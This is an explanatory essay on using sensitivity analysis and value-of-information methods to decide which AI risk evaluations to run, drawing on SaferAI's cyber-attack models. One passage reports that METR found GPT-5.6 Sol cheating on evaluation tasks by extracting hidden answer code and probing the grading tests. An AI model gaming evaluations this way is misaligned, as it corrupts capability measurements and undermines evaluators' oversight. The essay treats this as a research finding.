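Becker has a compromise. He warns that logarithms give too much weight to changes among trivially small values, and that they don't work at all for runs with zero harm. One of the transformations he tries instead is

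> log₂(1 + y/a)

where y is the harm and a is a threshold. Far below the threshold, this behaves almost like the original scale, so trivial differences stay small. Far above it, it behaves like a logarithm, so extreme runs no longer dominate. When Becker applied it to a second model of a waste store, a different input came out on top for most of the simulated period. An evaluator could set the threshold at the smallest yearly loss that would worry anyone, but that is a judgement about what matters, and other people may choose differently.

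### Comparing whole distributions

Borgonovo's own measure, called delta, avoids the choice of scale. Instead of looking at the variance, the analyst compares the whole distribution of the output before and after learning an input:

> δᵢ = ½ × E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ) | dy ]

In this formula, f(y) is the probability density of the output, which is like a smoothed histogram. The analyst fixes Xᵢ at one value, runs the simulation again and gets a second density, f(y | Xᵢ). The integral is the area between the two curves. The analyst averages this area over the possible values of Xᵢ and halves it, so that delta lies between 0 and 1. Delta is 0 if the output doesn't depend on the input.

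The halved area is also the most that learning Xᵢ could change the probability of any statement about the output, such as "losses will exceed $100m". In the four-factor example, delta is about 0.32 for actors, 0.07 for attempts, 0.13 for the success probability and 0.20 for damage. Learning the number of actors would therefore change the probability of some such statement by about 32 percentage points on average.

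These values are the same in dollars and in logarithms. "Losses will exceed $100m" means the same as "the base-10 logarithm of losses in dollars will exceed 8", so it has the same probability. An analyst can therefore calculate delta on whichever scale is more convenient and use the result on the other. In one example, Plischke found that a common method of estimating densities from samples failed on the original scale but worked after he took logarithms. Borgonovo, Tarantola and colleagues (2014), in *Transformations and invariance in the sensitivity analysis of computer experiments*, warn that measures which change under such transformations may lead to misleading conclusions.

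Delta doesn't require independent inputs either. This matters for SaferAI's cyber models, where the factors are correlated because each run uses a single expert's answers. With correlated factors, the standard Sobol shares no longer add up to the total variance, but delta, which Murray and colleagues use, is still well defined.

The delta's meaning changes slightly in such a simulation. Fixing the number of attackers at a high value mostly selects runs from the experts who gave high numbers, so it also selects those experts' views on damage. The delta for attackers then includes some of the uncertainty about damage. This is reasonable if being right about attackers makes an expert more credible about damage, but it isn't obvious that it does.

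Delta and variance can give different results for which input is most important. In Borgonovo's nuclear model, they gave the same four least important inputs but a different order for the top three.

Another weakness of delta is that it has a maximum. Narukawa, Guichard and Takata (2026), in *Uncertainty Importance Evaluation in Probabilistic Risk Assessment Using Wasserstein Distance*, moved one bell curve steadily away from another, and delta levelled off near 1 once the curves barely overlapped. A finding that raises the risk a thousandfold may therefore look hardly more important than one that raises it a hundredfold. They propose the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. This distance keeps growing as the curves move apart, and an analyst can split its square into a change in the average and a change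 in the shape. But the distance again depends on the scale, and they have so far tried it only on simple made-up distributions.

None of these measures accounts for how the answer would affect a decision. For that, an analyst needs the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI), which is the value of learning one input exactly before making the decision.

### Level, increase and uncertainty

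People often ask which factor "drives" the risk, and they can mean three different things:

| Question | Suitable measure | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the level of risk? | Birnbaum or Fussell–Vesely importance | Where to put a safeguard |
| What drives the increase due to AI? | Shapley attribution | Which effect of AI to limit |
| What drives the uncertainty? | Sobol indices or delta | What to investigate |

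The measures of what drives the level come from reliability engineering, where they show which component failures matter most to a system. An attack is similar, except that the events in question are the attacker's successes. The statistician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed one of them in 1969. It is the difference between the risk R if event i is certain and the risk if it is impossible:

> Birnbaum importance = R(pᵢ = 1) − R(pᵢ = 0)

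Fussell–Vesely importance is the share of the current risk that would disappear if the event became impossible:

> Fussell–Vesely importance = [R − R(pᵢ = 0)] / R

In the previous section's example, the gang had a 70% chance of gaining administrator rights because a software flaw worked 50% of the time and stolen passwords worked 40% of the time. The Birnbaum importance is 0.6 for the flaw and 0.5 for the passwords. If the company fixed the flaw, the gang's chance would fall from 70% to 40%. That is a relative reduction of 43%, which is the flaw's Fussell–Vesely importance. For the passwords it is 29%. Fixing the flaw is therefore a better safeguard than blocking the stolen passwords, if both cost the same.

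Fussell–Vesely importance is less helpful when every step of an attack is necessary. Stopping any one step stops the attack, so each has an importance of 100%.

Neither measure uses the ranges around the estimates, so the flaw would be just as important if everyone knew it worked exactly half the time. Nuclear analysts have long treated the level of risk and the uncertainty about it as separate problems. Pörn (1997), in *A decision-oriented measure of uncertainty importance for use in PSA*, says they need measures both of what contributes most to the frequency of an accident and of what contributes most to the uncertainty about it.

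To find out what drives the increase in risk due to AI, an analyst has to divide the increase among several changes that happen together. Suppose AI triples the success probability and raises the number of attempts by half, so that a risk of $100m becomes $450m. If the analyst counts the success probability first, it adds $200m and the attempts add $150m. If the attempts are counted first, they add only $50m and the success probability adds $300m.

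Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging over every possible order. The success probability then gets $250m and the attempts get $100m. Murray and colleagues apply the method to the logarithm of the risk, where the order makes no difference. Each factor's contribution is simply

> φᵢ = log(Uᵢ / Bᵢ)

where Uᵢ is the average value of the factor with AI and Bᵢ is the average without it. They divide each contribution by the sum of all the contributions, ignoring minus signs in that sum. In this example, the success probability gets 73% and the attempts get 27%. A factor that AI reduces gets a negative share.

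If AI had these effects in the four-factor model, the number of actors would account for none of the increase, but it would still be the largest source of uncertainty.

A Shapley chart can divide up either the increase in risk or the uncertainty, so readers need to check which one it shows. Francom and Nachtsheim describe using the Shapley method to divide up variance, with each interaction shared equally among the factors involved. In the four-factor example, this attributes about 46.5% of the dollar variance to actors, 6.3% to attempts, 16.2% to the success probability and 31.0% to damage. These shares add up to 100% and are fairly close to those on the logarithmic scale.

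The largest source of uncertainty can also depend on whether the analyst is estimating total risk or uplift. Suppose nobody knows whether there are 10 or 1,000 actors, but everyone agrees that AI would increase their number by 10% to 30%. The baseline number of actors then adds a lot of uncertainty about total risk, but very little about the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it, because the baseline cancels out. An analyst who wants to know what AI changes should run the sensitivity analysis on that ratio. If the question is how many extra dollars of damage AI causes, the baseline matters again, and no test of an AI system will reduce uncertainty about the baseline.

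### Disagreement between experts and doubt within each

Once an analyst has found the most uncertain factor, it is useful to know why the range is so wide. The experts may disagree with one another, or each of them may be unsure. The same rule that underlies the first-order Sobol index separates the two:

> Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | expert]) + E[Var(Y | expert)]

The total variance is the sum of two parts. The variance of the experts' average answers measures their disagreement, and the average variance of the experts' own distributions measures individual doubt. In SaferAI's simulation, an analyst can treat the random choice of expert as one more input. That input's first-order index is the share of the variance that comes from disagreement.

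Suppose one expert is 90% sure that there are between 10 and 100 actors, and another is 90% sure that there are between 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, about 73% of the combined variance comes from disagreement between the experts. If both had said 10 to 1,000, the combined range would be similar, but all of the variance would come from each expert's own uncertainty.

Disagreement between experts is often easier to reduce, since a discussion may clear up a misunderstanding or bring out data that only one expert has seen. If they still disagree, the analyst can ask what each would expect to see if they were right. Someone who thinks there are 500 gangs should expect police investigations to turn up more distinct groups than someone who thinks there are 30. An evaluation is most useful for reducing the disagreement if the experts predict different results.

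If the experts all share the same doubt, discussion will not help much, because none of them has the missing information. They need new evidence, such as incident data or an uplift study. Less disagreement does not always mean progress, because experts may move closer together out of politeness, and they can all be wrong in the same direction.

The split also depends on how confident people tend to be. An expert with an unusual view can give a narrow range, which adds to the measured disagreement, or a wide one, which adds to the measured doubt. Murray and colleagues checked whether their nine human experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, averaging 0.38. Some experts apparently didn't adjust their confidence much when their views were unusual. An analyst therefore shouldn't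 put too much weight on the exact split, though the correlations don't show who was right.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because probabilities have an upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, perhaps because nobody has yet seen what criminals would do with AI systems that can solve the harder tasks.

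Experts can disagree about the factors in a risk model and still agree on the total. For example, one expert might expect 300 actors who succeed 2% of the time, while another expects 30 actors who succeed 20% of the time. Their estimates of each factor differ tenfold, but both predict six successful attacks. If a study then found that there are 100 actors, and both experts accepted this but kept their estimates of the success rate, they would predict 2 and 20 successful attacks, a tenfold difference.

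An analyst can test how disagreement about one factor affects the experts' estimates of total risk. The analyst replaces each expert's distribution for that factor with the same one, reruns the simulation, and sees whether the estimates move closer together or further apart.

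## Is the largest uncertainty always the one to test?

No. An evaluation is worth running only if its result could change what somebody does, it can reduce the uncertainty, and the expected gain is larger than the cost. The input that adds the most uncertainty to a risk estimate can fail any of these conditions.

The bicycle owner in the first section learned far more about the risk of theft from police statistics than from testing the lock. But if the station is the only place to park and the bicycle already has the best lock in the shop, the statistics won't change what the owner does, even though they make the risk estimate much more precise.

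*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem on a larger scale. Switzerland had three possible sites for an underground nuclear waste store, and one criterion for choosing between them was the probability that erosion would expose the store within a million years. An uncertain factor may change that probability a lot and still leave the same site ahead. Straub and colleagues argue that further analysis should focus on the factors that are more likely to change which site is best, even if they have a smaller effect on the probability.

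### Value of information

The value of information is how much we expect a decision to improve if we learn something before making it. The theory comes from research on business decisions. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) developed ways to estimate, before paying for a sample, how much it would improve a decision.

In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard published an example about a company bidding for a contract. The company's own cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1m, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between $0 and $2m. With no further information, the best bid is $1.25m and the expected profit is about $281,000. Learning its own cost in advance would raise the company's expected profit by only about $10,000. Learning the rival bid would raise it by about $281,000, because the company could bid just below it. The rival bid has four times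 the variance of the cost, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much. Learning both would add about $302,000, slightly more than the two separate gains combined, so valuing studies one at a time can be a mistake.

Health economists now use these methods to decide whether a treatment needs another trial. They first put health and money on one scale, which *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) writes as

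> net benefit = λ × health effect − cost

where λ is the amount of money that one unit of health is worth to the decision-maker. According to *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value* (2015), health economists were slow to adopt value of information despite its advantages, and the most useful version takes a lot of computation. Engineers have used it even less. Straub and colleagues find this surprising, since most engineering models exist to support decisions.

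Let θ stand for all the uncertain inputs of a model and NB(a, θ) for the net benefit of option a. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the value of learning every input exactly before deciding:

> EVPI = E[maxₐ NB(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)]

The last term describes a decision made now, in which the decision-maker picks the option with the best average over all possible values of θ. In the other term, the decision-maker learns θ first, picks the best option for that value, and then averages over all possible values.

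The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the value of learning one input φ exactly:

> EVPPI(φ) = E[maxₐ E[NB(a, θ) | φ]] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)]

Real studies are imperfect. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of seeing the result X of one particular study:

> EVSI(X) = E[maxₐ E[NB(a, θ) | X]] − maxₐ E[NB(a, θ)]

None of these can be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore the information. If a study is only informative about φ, then, as *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019) points out, its EVSI can't exceed the EVPPI of φ. An analyst can therefore use the EVPPI to reject a study without designing it. If learning the exact answer is worth $1m, no study of the question is worth $2m. For a study that passes this check, *Value of Information* (2017) subtracts the cost:

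> expected net benefit of a study = EVSI − cost of the study

### Paying for a safeguard

In this example with invented numbers, cyber attacks that would happen without AI cause a baseline harm of either $20 million or $180 million a year. An AI model adds either $5 million or $45 million a year. In each case the two values are equally likely, and the two kinds of harm are independent.

The developer can pay 16 for a safeguard that removes 80% of the AI-caused harm. It counts a dollar of harm the same as a dollar of cost and wants the lowest average total of the two.

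The baseline is the larger uncertainty when measured by variance. It is always 80 above or below its average of 100, so its variance is 80² = 6,400. The AI-caused harm is always 20 above or below its average of 25, so its variance is 20² = 400. The baseline therefore contributes 6,400 / 6,800 = 94% of the variance of the total, and the AI-caused harm contributes 6%.

The decision depends only on the AI-caused harm and the price of the safeguard:

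| AI-caused harm | Cost without the safeguard | Cost with the safeguard | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 + 16 = 17 | No safeguard |
| 45 | 45 | 9 + 16 = 25 | Safeguard |
| Unknown (average) | 25 | 5 + 16 = 21 | Safeguard |

Without further information, the developer should buy the safeguard, because 21 is less than 25. Adding the average baseline harm of 100 gives totals of 121 with the safeguard and 125 without it.

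If the developer learned that the baseline was 20, the expected totals would be 41 with the safeguard and 45 without it. If the baseline was 180, they would be 201 and 205. The safeguard lowers the total by 4 in both cases, so the developer would buy it either way. The EVPPI of the baseline is therefore 0, although learning it would remove 94% of the variance.

If the developer learned the size of the AI-caused harm instead, the cost would be 5 half of the time, when it would skip the safeguard, and 25 the other half, when it would buy it. The average is 15, compared with 21 now, so the EVPPI is 6. The gain comes entirely from not buying the safeguard when it would cost 16 and prevent only 4 in harm. The EVPI is also 6, because also learning the baseline would add nothing.

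The ranking by variance gets even worse if the analyst assumes that the developer will buy the safeguard. The remaining AI-caused harm is then either 1 or 9, with a variance of 16, about 0.2% of the total. Straub and colleagues warn that an outcome's sensitivity to an input can depend on which option the decision-maker picks, so an analyst shouldn't measure it without considering the decision.

A different decision can reverse the result. If the developer could instead pay 16 for a general defence that removes 20% of the baseline harm, that defence would prevent either 4 or 36, the same amounts as the safeguard. The baseline would then have an EVPPI of 6 and the AI-caused harm an EVPPI of 0. A ranking of evaluations by value of information therefore applies only to a particular decision. A government deciding how much to spend on cyber defence may need different studies from a developer deciding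 on safeguards.

The value of an evaluation also depends on the safeguard's price, and is highest when the decision is close. The safeguard prevents harm worth between 4 and 36. The developer would always buy it at a price of 3 and never at a price of 40, so learning the AI-caused harm would be worth nothing at either price. The EVPPI is highest, at 8, when the safeguard costs 20 and the developer has no reason to prefer buying it or not.

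The test's value also depends on the weight the developer gives to harm to other people, which plays the same role as λ in health economics. If the developer counts a dollar of other people's losses as less than about 44 cents, even the larger AI-caused harm won't justify the safeguard. The test is then worthless to the developer, although it is still worth up to $6m a year to society.

### An imperfect test

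No test would reveal the AI-caused harm exactly. Suppose the developer can run an evaluation that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the true harm is 5 or 45. Before running it, the developer considers a high and a low result equally likely.

| Test result | Chance that the harm is 45 | Expected AI-caused harm | Cost without the safeguard | Cost with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
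| High | 80% | 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 5 = 37 | 37 | 7.4 + 16 = 23.4 |
| Low | 20% | 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 5 = 13 | 13 | 2.6 + 16 = 18.6 |

After a high result, the developer buys the safeguard and has an expected cost of $23.4m. After a low result, the developer doesn't buy it and has an expected cost of $13m. The average is ($23.4m + $13m) / 2 = $18.2m. Without the test the expected cost was $21m, so the EVSI is $2.8m. The developer should run the test if it costs $1m but not if it costs $3m.

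The value falls quickly as the test gets less accurate. If the test is right with probability q, then for any q above 62.5%

> EVSI = 16q − 10

At 70% the test is worth 1.2. At 60% it is worth nothing, because a low result would still leave an expected harm of 21, and the safeguard would prevent 16.8 of that and costs 16. The test would still slightly reduce the uncertainty about AI-caused harm, but no result would change the developer's decision.

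Testing cannot reduce every uncertainty. Nobody can learn in advance how high the worst flood of the coming decades will be, so Straub and colleagues recommend averaging over this kind of uncertainty, called aleatory, before calculating the value of information. Other facts are knowable in principle, but no practical study would reveal them. For example, nobody can run a realistic uplift study with elite state hackers, as the second section explained. A question like this can have a high EVPPI while every available study has an EVSI near zero.

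The 2.8 is also a value per year. In medicine, analysts multiply the value per patient by the number of patients a year and by the number of years considered, as *Expected Value of Sample Information to Guide the Design* does for clinical trials. The results of AI evaluations are useful for much less time. If the developer replaces the model after six months, the test is worth 1.4, or only 0.7 if the result takes three of those months to arrive. A result that several developers can use is worth more.

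Someone also has to be able to act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a study of one company's AI agent, argues that an evaluation has value only through repairs that would not have been made without it. The company got new findings every fortnight for five months but updated the live system only three times. The study suggests that progress was limited by a shortage of repairs rather than of information, though it notes that a policy of bundling many changes into a few updates would produce the same pattern. If repairs were the limit, testing more often would have helped very little.

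### Starting with cheap tests

Regulators face a similar problem when they require evaluations. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) discusses it for the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. EU law also requires the regulator's demands to be proportionate. Mougan and colleagues say the regulator must weigh what an evaluation reveals about a risk against its burden on the provider, including money, time and access to sensitive parts of the model. They add that there is no agreed method for doing this yet.

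They suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. The cheapest of three possible evaluations, HonestCyberEval, gives the model the code segments that contain the planted flaws. If a model fails even with this help, it probably can't find and exploit flaws in practice. Success is much weaker evidence that it can, because a real attacker would have to find the right code first. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work but harder to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

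The safeguard example shows why this order can work. Suppose the model always passes a screening test if the AI-caused harm is 45, but passes only half the time if the harm is 5. Overall, the model fails a quarter of the time. A failure proves that the harm is 5 and saves the developer 12, so the test has an EVSI of 3. This is slightly more than the EVSI of the test that is right 80% of the time, even though the screening test wrongly passes half of the models whose harm is 5.

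If the model passes, the chance that the harm is 45 rises from one half to two thirds. The 80% test is then worth only about 0.5, assuming the two tests' errors are independent, while a perfect test would be worth 4. After a worrying screening result, the developer therefore needs a much better test, and another mediocre one would probably waste money.

### SaferAI's two criteria

Murray and colleagues would look for the parameter whose uncertainty most affects the upper bound of the risk, or the most influential expert disagreement. Neither criterion refers to a decision, but in some situations they lead to the same choice as value of information.

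In the safeguard example, the upper-bound criterion selects the wrong input. Before the safeguard, the total harm is 25, 65, 185 or 225, each with 25% probability. Fixing the baseline at its average lowers the highest value from 225 to 145, whereas fixing the AI-caused harm at its average lowers it only to 205. An analyst who followed this criterion would study the baseline, even though doing so would not improve the decision.

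The criterion works better if the decision itself depends on the upper bound. Imagine a rule that allows the developer to release the model only if the highest plausible total harm is below a limit:

| Limit | Could learning the baseline allow a release? | Could learning the AI-caused harm allow a release? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Yes: if it is 20, the highest total is 65 | No: even if it is 5, the highest total is 185 |
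| 200 | Yes | Yes |
| 300 | Release is already allowed | Release is already allowed |

The criterion picks the only input that matters if the limit is 100, but if the limit is 300, neither input is worth studying, however uncertain the total is. A limit on total harm would be a strange rule for deciding whether to release an AI model, though, because blocking the release doesn't change the baseline. If the limit applied only to AI-caused harm, the baseline would not affect the decision.

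Reducing uncertainty is also the right goal if the decision is simply which number to publish. *Value of Information* includes this case by treating the choice of an estimate as a decision, and *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* does the same for models of health impacts. If the penalty for an estimate d is its squared distance from the true risk Y, the best estimate is the average of Y and the expected penalty is Var(Y). After learning an input X, the expected penalty is E[Var(Y | X)]. The difference is

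> EVPPI(X) = Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | X)] = Var(E[Y | X])

This is the first-order Sobol index multiplied by the total variance, so both rank the inputs identically. Ranking inputs by their share of the variance is therefore reasonable for an institute that publishes risk estimates without knowing who will use them. Murray and colleagues explain value of information as changing the uncertainty around the risk, which fits this case well but is much less suited to a developer who must decide whether to pay for a safeguard.

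Whether an expert disagreement is worth settling depends on whether the experts would give different advice. If one expert is sure that the baseline is 20 and another that it is 180, they disagree about most of the risk, but both would advise buying the safeguard. If one is sure that the AI-caused harm is 5 and the other that it is 45, they disagree much less about the total, but they would give opposite advice. A developer who trusts both equally would gain 6 from finding out who is right. A tenfold disagreement about AI-caused harm, between 45 and 450, would not matter, because the safeguard is worth buying in both cases.

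This criterion can also miss a valuable test. If every expert gives a 50% chance to each value of the AI-caused harm, the experts don't disagree, but the EVPPI is still 6.

An analyst can avoid some of these mistakes by applying sensitivity analysis to the difference between two options instead of to the total risk. In the example, buying the safeguard saves

> 0.8 × AI-caused harm − 16

The baseline has cancelled out, so all of the variance comes from the AI-caused harm. To decide whether the test is worth running, the analyst still has to check whether the sign of the saving could change. At a safeguard price of 3, all of the variance would still come from the AI-caused harm, but the saving would be positive for both values of the harm, so the test would be worthless.

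One practical advantage of SaferAI's criteria is that they need only a risk model. To calculate value of information, the analyst also needs a list of options, with the cost and effect of each, and developers often haven't settled these before they test. If a company can't say what it would do differently after a high result than after a low one, it can't calculate EVPPI, and it is doubtful whether the test is worth much to it.

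### A test that left much of the uncertainty

An evaluation can address the right question without answering it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long skilled people need for software tasks that the model completes half of the time.

The model cheated on METR's tasks at a higher detected rate than any public model that METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to check its work. The result depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts:

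| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If a developer had planned to add safeguards above, say, 50 hours, the choice of scoring rule would have determined whether it added them. Running the same tasks more often might narrow each interval, but METR still would not know which row to use. Tasks with fewer loopholes would probably reduce the uncertainty more.

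METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The time horizon apparently contributed little to the conclusion.

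METR could still have been right to run the test, because EVSI is an expectation calculated in advance and METR couldn't know how much the model would cheat. The cheating also told METR about more than capability. METR reports it among the model's undesirable tendencies, and was somewhat reassured that the behaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI had detected and reported similar incidents. But an evaluator planning the next time-horizon test should expect it to be less valuable unless the cheating problem is fixed first.

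### A prototype for biological risk

In *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling*, Marx (2026) tried to automate the whole process, from building a risk model to ranking its parts by EVPPI. Marx built the prototype in a weekend at a hackathon on AI and biology in April 2026.

The program starts from a single document, the 2024 *National Blueprint for Biodefense* by the US Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. From it, a language model writes chains of events that lead from a source of risk, such as a shortage of public-health workers, to a harm, such as deaths in an outbreak. The program then looks for events with similar descriptions in different chains. For each pair, one call to a language model proposes a common label, and another scores the idea of merging them from 0 to 10. The program merges pairs that score 8 or more, unless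 doing so would create a loop. The result is one large graph with events as nodes.

Next, a language model estimates how likely each event is if one of its causes occurs, giving a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. It also estimates the harm of each outcome in dollars. The program fits Beta and PERT distributions to these answers and runs a Monte Carlo simulation.

Marx then ranks the nodes in several ways, including by Birnbaum importance, which measures how much the expected harm changes if an event is certain rather than impossible. For EVPPI, the program compares the lowest expected harm achievable by choosing an intervention now with the average achievable if the decision-maker learned the node's probability before choosing. This requires a simulation inside a simulation, because the program has to find the best intervention again for every value the probability might take,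 which takes a lot of computation on large graphs.

These are some of the results for nodes in the middle of the graph:

| Event | Rank by Birnbaum importance | Rank by EVPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines become less effective | 1 | 13 |
| Unmitigated first-wave transmission | 3 | 1 |
| Sustained transmission resumes | 5 | 27 |
| Inconsistent public messaging | 39 | 6 |
| Government agencies' policies contradict each other | 42 | 3 |

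The rankings differ a lot. A loss of vaccine effectiveness would do enormous harm, but learning its probability would help less in choosing an intervention than learning how likely government agencies are to contradict each other.

The ranking is not much use for choosing AI evaluations, though. Of the 27 events in the EVPPI chart, only two come from a chain that starts with AI: the public refusing a recommended vaccine, in 16th place, and the spread of tailored anti-vaccine content, in 25th. Most of the others concern outbreaks and the public response to them, which no test of an AI system would measure, probably because the source document is about biodefence in general. The top two events, "unmitigated first-wave transmission" and "uncontrolled first wave", also look like the same event. The merging step seems to have missed this duplicate. In Marx's own check, that step identified only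 74% of true duplicates and wrongly approved 16% of the pairs it should have kept apart.

Marx warns readers on the first page not to base decisions on the estimates or rankings. He says he isn't an expert on biological risk and couldn't judge the quality of the chains. An AI system wrote nearly all of the code, and Marx didn't review it as thoroughly as he thinks he should have. The language models repeatedly refused to discuss biological dangers, so the graph may leave out some of the most serious ones.

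Marx's report also doesn't specify the decision. It doesn't list the interventions that the program compares, and the EVPPI formula includes the harm that remains after each intervention but not what the intervention costs. In the safeguard example, leaving out the price of 16 would always make the safeguard the best choice, so the EVPPI of AI-caused harm would fall from 6 to 0.

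## What have the cyber-attack models shown?

Murray and colleagues found that, in SaferAI's nine models of cyber attacks, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage all contributed similarly to the uncertainty about total risk. This doesn't single out one factor to test or give a ranking of evaluations. Other results from the same study are more helpful, and two other research groups have found different ways to use a risk model to choose a specific test.

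### The nine scenarios

The scenarios range from a lone amateur to one of the most capable states:

| Attacker | Target | Attack | Estimated risk with the AI of 2025, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Small companies and regional banks | Phishing, then a falsified invoice | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three criminals | Organisations with a lot of private data | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
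| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized companies | Phishing for passwords to sell | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Overloading online services | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Company with 75 to 250 employees | Ransomware | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Company with hundreds or thousands of employees | Ransomware | Lower |
| State hackers | Regional electricity supplier | Sabotage | Higher |
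| State hackers | Large electricity supplier | Sabotage | Higher |
| Elite state hackers | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage | Lower |

Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against the smaller company, and simulated experts made the estimates for the other models. All nine models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system, without working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their defences in response.

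Murray and colleagues ran each model for the best AI systems of October 2025 and for a system that reliably solves even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The estimated risk was much higher for the second.

Murray and colleagues had to use some guesswork to estimate how capable the best AI systems of 2025 were. The best published result on BountyBench came from an OpenAI system that had detected the flaw in five tasks, which came 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in SaferAI's difficulty ranking of 47 tasks. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. They still think they probably underestimated what the best AI could do, because nobody had published BountyBench results for newer systems.

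In the two scenarios where AI seems to lower the risk, the simulated experts argued that current AI tools would mostly get in the way of skilled attackers and might mislead them. But part of the fall comes from the shape of their estimates, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline. This lowers the average of a skewed quantity even if the most likely value stays the same.

For example, a PERT distribution for the number of gangs, with a range of 1 to 40 and a most likely value of 10, has an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert kept 10 as the most likely value but narrowed the range to 8 to 12, the average number of gangs would drop by 26%, to 10, although the expert never claimed that AI would reduce it. If all four factors fell by a quarter in this way, the estimated risk would fall by 68%. An evaluator who mistook this for a real reduction in risk might wrongly decide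 that espionage needs no testing.

### No factor stood out

Murray and colleagues calculated Borgonovo's delta for the four factors in every scenario to find the sources of uncertainty. They report that learning any one factor would not be enough to explain the distribution of total risk, and conclude that all four contribute similarly. The conclusion doesn't follow from that observation alone, because no single factor explained the distribution in the third section's invented four-factor example either, yet the deltas ranged from 0.07 to 0.32.

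If the four factors really are similar, no single study will settle how large the risk is. The evaluator should consider which uncertainty is easiest to reduce and which would affect a decision. Tests of AI systems mostly provide evidence about the probability of success. The other three factors depend heavily on how criminals and victims behave, so incident reports and police data may be more useful for estimating them than another benchmark.

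The factors may also look more alike than they are because each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert. Suppose there are two experts, both completely certain. One expects 10 attackers making 100 attempts each, and the other expects 1,000 attackers making 101 attempts each. Learning either number reveals which expert the computer picked, and therefore the total risk. Both factors get a delta of 0.5, although the experts disagree a hundredfold about the number of attackers and by only 1% about the attempts per attacker. Real experts give overlapping ranges, which weakens the effect. An analyst could check how much it matters by calculating delta separately for each expert.

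Four factors are also too few for choosing a test, because "probability of success" covers every step from getting into the network to getting paid, and an evaluator needs to know which step is most uncertain. The baseline ranges for the smaller ransomware attack, listed in the second section, are enough for a rough calculation. This calculation assumes that each range is lognormal and that the steps are independent, though neither assumption is quite true.

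| Part of the ransomware model | High ÷ low |
|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 40 |
| Attempts per gang | 7 |
| Success in all eight steps up to the theft of the files | 12 |

The success rate for a chain of eight uncertain steps has a wider range than the number of attempts, even though no probability can exceed 100%. Three steps account for about 92% of the variance in the logarithm of the success rate. Running malicious code contributes 38%, and getting into the network and gaining administrator rights contribute 27% each. An evaluator could safely ignore the uncertainty about exploring the network, for example, because it contributes less than 2%.

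These ranges describe attacks without AI, so no test of an AI system would narrow them. But an analyst could do the same calculation with the experts' estimates for attacks with AI, and the result would be much more useful for choosing tests than a comparison of four broad factors.

### Where AI helped attackers most

The Shapley analysis, which divides up the increase in risk rather than the uncertainty, didn't show one main factor either. A factor that explained most of the increase in one scenario was often unimportant in another, or even reduced the risk. The only consistent result was that the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought that attackers would lack the infrastructure to make more attempts, and would run a greater risk of being caught if they did.

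AI made the most difference to five steps of an attack: initial access, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, moving to other machines, and the final step that does the damage. The first three are also the most uncertain steps in the rough calculation above, which makes them good candidates for testing. But the pattern varies a lot between scenarios. Initial access was among the most important steps in many scenarios, while in others its estimated success rate fell.

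Murray and colleagues used two pairs of scenarios to explore whether AI lets attackers take on larger victims. For ransomware, they found no clear sign of this. The number of gangs attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The results for electricity suppliers were mixed. More attackers went after large suppliers as AI improved, but successful attacks on them increased less than those on small ones.

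The results depend so much on the scenario that one set of tests is unlikely to suit all nine. A developer worried about phishing needs to know how many more attacks AI makes possible, because the estimated number of attacks rose especially steeply in that scenario. A test of exploit development would be more relevant to sabotage of a large electricity supplier. In the simulated experts' assessments, current AI couldn't yet help much with the sophisticated exploits involved, but a system able to saturate the benchmarks probably could.

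### What the human experts disagreed about

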